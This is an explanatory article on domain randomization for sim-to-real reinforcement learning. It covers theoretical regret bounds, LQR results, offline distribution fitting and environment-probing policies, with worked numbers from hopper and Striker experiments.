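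A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose two settings call for different actions and the wrong action loses Δ points per step. Because results are noisy, it takes about 1/Δ² steps to tell the settings apart. In a 1,000-step episode with Δ = 0.1, that takes about 100 steps and the policy loses about 10 points. With Δ = 0.001, the episode is too short to tell them apart, but the policy loses at most 1 point. The worst case is at about Δ = 0.03, where telling them apart takes the whole episode and the policy loses about 30 points, close to √1,000.

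The upper bound is too loose to predict the loss on a task like the hopper. With three settings, D = 10, 1,000 steps and a constant of 1, the second row gives about 4,600, but the loss in an episode cannot exceed 1,000. The bound would fall below the maximum possible loss only for episodes longer than about 31,000 steps.

### Why the best average policy can't be much worse

The proof has two steps. The first constructs a policy that does well in every setting. If the settings are distinguishable, this policy takes two candidate settings, goes to the state where they differ most, repeats the most revealing action many times and discards the candidate that fits the results worse. With M settings, one candidate remains after M − 1 rounds, and the policy follows the best policy for that setting until the episode ends. The testing phase hardly grows with episode length, so the loss in every setting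 is at most some number C.

If the settings are too similar to tell apart at the start, the policy assumes it is in the one with the highest possible reward. It acts optimally for that setting until the results contradict the assumption, then rules the setting out and moves to the next.

The second step uses an average to bound the gap in the true setting. The ensemble policy has the highest average return by definition, so its average gap can't exceed C, and its gaps across the M settings add up to at most M · C. No gap is negative, because no policy beats the best policy for a given setting, so the gap in the true setting can't exceed that total. With five settings and C = 40, this bound is 200.

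The argument uses only the ensemble policy's average return, so it doesn't show what the trained policy does, including whether it performs any tests.

### Does the guarantee cover a hopper?

As stated, it doesn't. The theorems require that the body can get from any state to any other, and a hopper that falls can't get back up, because its episode is over. (This is an inference from the assumption, which Chen and colleagues state for decision problems in general.)

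The paper shows why the assumption matters with a problem in which the first move determines the entire return. There are M possible first moves, and in each of the M settings a different one leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. All the others lead to a state with no reward and no exit. With ten settings, a policy picks the wrong move nine times in ten and gets no return. Memory doesn't help, because the policy gets information about its setting only after the first move.

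The hopper's case is less extreme, since each torque lasts only 0.008 seconds and a single slightly wrong one rarely causes a fall. The averaging step also doesn't need the assumption. If some policy loses at most 300 points in each of three settings, the policy with the best average score loses at most 900 in any of them. EPOpt's experiments suggest that the hopper has a policy that meets this condition, though no one has proved it.

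The theorems also assume that the true setting is among the candidates, and being close to one of them is not always enough. *SPiDR* (2025), a method for safe transfer from simulation, includes a counterexample with two actions and a safety limit. The more rewarding action stays within the limit in every simulator, so a policy trained on the ensemble learns to take it. In the real system it slightly exceeds the limit, however close the simulators are to reality.

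Chen and colleagues extend their result to continuous ranges of settings, such as all torso masses from 3 to 9. The bound then divides C by the probability that training draws a setting close to the true one. It also requires the policy's return to change smoothly as the setting varies near the true one, which is doubtful for a hopper because a slightly heavier torso can turn a full episode into an early fall.

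Without smoothness, a policy can lose a large share of the possible return in a rare setting. In another of their examples, one action always earns 0.5 per step. A second action earns less than 0.25 in 4,004 settings, but earns 1 in the remaining setting. Trying the second action loses at least 0.25 in nearly every episode. Over 1,000 steps it could gain 500 points in the rare setting, but that averages only about 0.12 per episode across all 4,005 settings. The policy with the best average return therefore never tries it, and earns 500 points less than it could in the rare setting. Training on the worst tenth of episodes wouldn't help either, because the policy returns 500 in every setting, so the rare one doesn't stand out.

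Finally, the hopper's torques are continuous, but Xu and Tran (2026) write in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* that all the bounds of this kind they know of require, at a minimum, a finite set of actions.

### What theory adds for linear systems

Linear-quadratic control, the setting of Doyle's counterexample, allows continuous actions and gives sharper results. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) points out that ensemble training can produce less cautious controllers than robust control does, because it doesn't optimize only for the worst case.

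The 2025 study by Fujinami and colleagues measures the difference when the possible settings come from data. The experimenter records N runs of an unknown linear machine, estimates its coefficients, and then designs a memoryless controller in one of three ways:

| Method | What the controller optimizes |
|---|---|
| Trust the estimate | Cost on the estimated machine |
| Ensemble training | Average cost over the machines that fit the data |
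| Robust control | Worst loss, relative to the best controller, over the same machines |

In all three cases, the extra cost compared with a perfectly informed controller falls in proportion to 1/N. Ensemble training and trusting the estimate both match the best possible rate, up to a constant. The bound for robust control is higher because it treats every direction of uncertainty as if it were as harmful as the worst. If three uncertain quantities contribute 10, 1 and 1 to the extra cost, the bounds for the first two methods use the sum, 12, while the bound for robust control uses three times the largest, 30.

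With little data, a controller designed as if the estimate were exact does worst. In simulations of a machine with three state variables, repeated with 500 random seeds, ensemble training and robust control both stabilized the machine after fewer recorded runs than that controller needed. Fujinami and colleagues can prove such an advantage for robust control but not for ensemble training. They cannot rule out that a controller that does well on average performs very badly on machines close to the true one. Average-return training showed the same weakness on the hopper.

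Other results concern whether training finds the best average controller. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie assume that at least one gain stabilizes every setting, an assumption that fails for the pair of systems with a = 1.1 and −1.1. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) prove in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* that drawing new systems at every update, as EPOpt does, leads to the best controller. In their experiments, this also gave better and more consistent controllers than reusing a fixed set of systems with the same amount of computation.

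Their proof requires a starting controller that stabilizes every system, and a spread of systems no larger than

1 / (50,000 · max(size of the coefficients, 1) · (best cost)⁶)

In the simplest machine, the error changes only when the controller pushes it. With equal weight on error and effort, the best cost is 1.62 per step, and the condition permits a spread of less than one part in a million. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training may well work over much wider ranges, though the proof does not come close to covering a mass range of 3 to 9.

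### Narrowing the distribution beforehand

A policy with memory has less to work out if the setting is less uncertain before it runs. EPOpt's Bayesian step narrows the distribution of simulator settings by running new episodes in the target. Offline domain randomization instead looks for the distribution that makes existing recorded transitions most likely, then trains the policy on it.

Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, prove that with enough data the fitted distribution shrinks to a single point at the true parameters, provided the true system belongs to the simulator family and the recordings contain enough information to identify it. Otherwise, the fit converges only to a set of distributions that explain the recordings equally well. For example, recordings of a hopper in midair carry no information about ground friction,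 however many there are.

Combining this with Chen and colleagues' averaging step suggests a smaller gap. That step multiplies C by 20 when 20 settings are equally likely, but only by 2 when the fitted distribution gives the true setting a probability of one half.

The guarantee describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, and doesn't give the number of recordings needed to reach a certain accuracy. Like EPOpt's Bayesian step, the fit finds only the closest match within the simulator family if the true system lies outside it.

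### Probing the body before using it

Zhou, Pinto and Gupta (2019), in *Environment Probing Interaction Policies*, trained a separate policy whose only purpose is to reveal the setting. They varied eight physical parameters of the hopper: the masses of its four body parts, the damping of its three joints, and ground friction. Each parameter had five values in training, which gives 390,625 settings. The test values were not used in training and mostly fell between the training values.

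The method works in four stages:

1. Train an ordinary hopper policy in one setting, run it with some random actions in many settings, and record the transitions.
2. Train two networks to predict the next state. One receives only the state and action, while the other also receives a compressed record of a 10-step probe in the same setting.
3. Train the probing policy, with a reward equal to the amount by which its probe reduces the prediction error. (The printed formula has the sign reversed.)
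4. Train the hopping policy on varied settings, with the compressed record as an extra input.

They also tested the method on Striker, in which a simulated robot arm hits a ball toward a target and the ball's mass and damping vary. The table gives the hopper's return, where higher is better, and the ball's final distance from the target, where lower is better:

| What the policy receives | Hopper | Striker |
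|---|---|---|
| Current state, trained in one setting | 414 ± 313 | 1.66 m |
| Current state, trained on varied settings | 1,025 ± 49 | 0.30 m |
| Also estimates of the physical parameters | 1,033 ± 81 | 1.11 m |
| Also 10 random steps | 1,101 ± 27 | 0.41 m |
| Also the last 10 steps | 1,143 ± 156 | 0.26 m |
| Current state, with a recurrent network | 917 ± 180 | 0.42 m |
| Also the record of a learned probe | 1,303 ± 173 | 0.16 m |
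| Also the true physical parameters | 1,474 ± 205 | 0.13 m |

With full knowledge of the setting (last row), the return on the hopper was 44 percent higher than with the memoryless ensemble policy, and the learned probe achieved more than half of that gain. The benefit is even clearer in Striker, probably because the arm can't correct its stroke once the ball is rolling.

Ordinary memory helped much less. In Zhou and colleagues' table, the recurrent network did worse than the memoryless policy on both tasks, and only the policy given the last 10 steps did better on both. They write, however, that the recurrent network and the policies given random or recent steps all did better. Recurrent networks also trained poorly in Packer and colleagues' benchmark, so the guarantee for an ideal policy with memory may not apply to the policies that training finds.

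Estimating every physical parameter was not the best strategy. The estimates were very accurate when two hopper parameters varied, but their mean squared error was about 1,000 times larger when eight did. The policy that relied on the estimates barely beat the memoryless one. The compressed probe record, by contrast, only had to contain information that helped predict the body's motion.

The main comparison favors the probe because the software reset the hopper to its starting pose after the 10 probing steps, so probing carried no penalty. When the hopping policy had to continue from wherever the probe left the body, its return fell to 1,193 ± 304. This is still higher than every alternative except the policy given the true parameters, but the margin over the policy given the last 10 steps is small compared with the spread. On Striker, the advantage over the memoryless policy disappeared.

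Even the policy that knew the true parameters reached a hopper return of only 1,474, well short of the 2,500 that marks a full episode of steady hopping in EPOpt. The two studies varied different parameters and used different networks, so the 44 percent can't be applied to EPOpt. In EPOpt, ensemble training without memory already brought the median return close to the published return for a network trained and tested on a standard hopper, so knowing the setting could hardly have raised it much.

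Dai and colleagues' two-legged robot provides stronger evidence for memory, since the memoryless policy trained on wide ranges crouched and the one with memory did not. This may be because a policy with memory can use a cautious gait only when conditions require it. However, the policy with memory handled the heavy load less reliably than the policy they had adapted to that load in advance.
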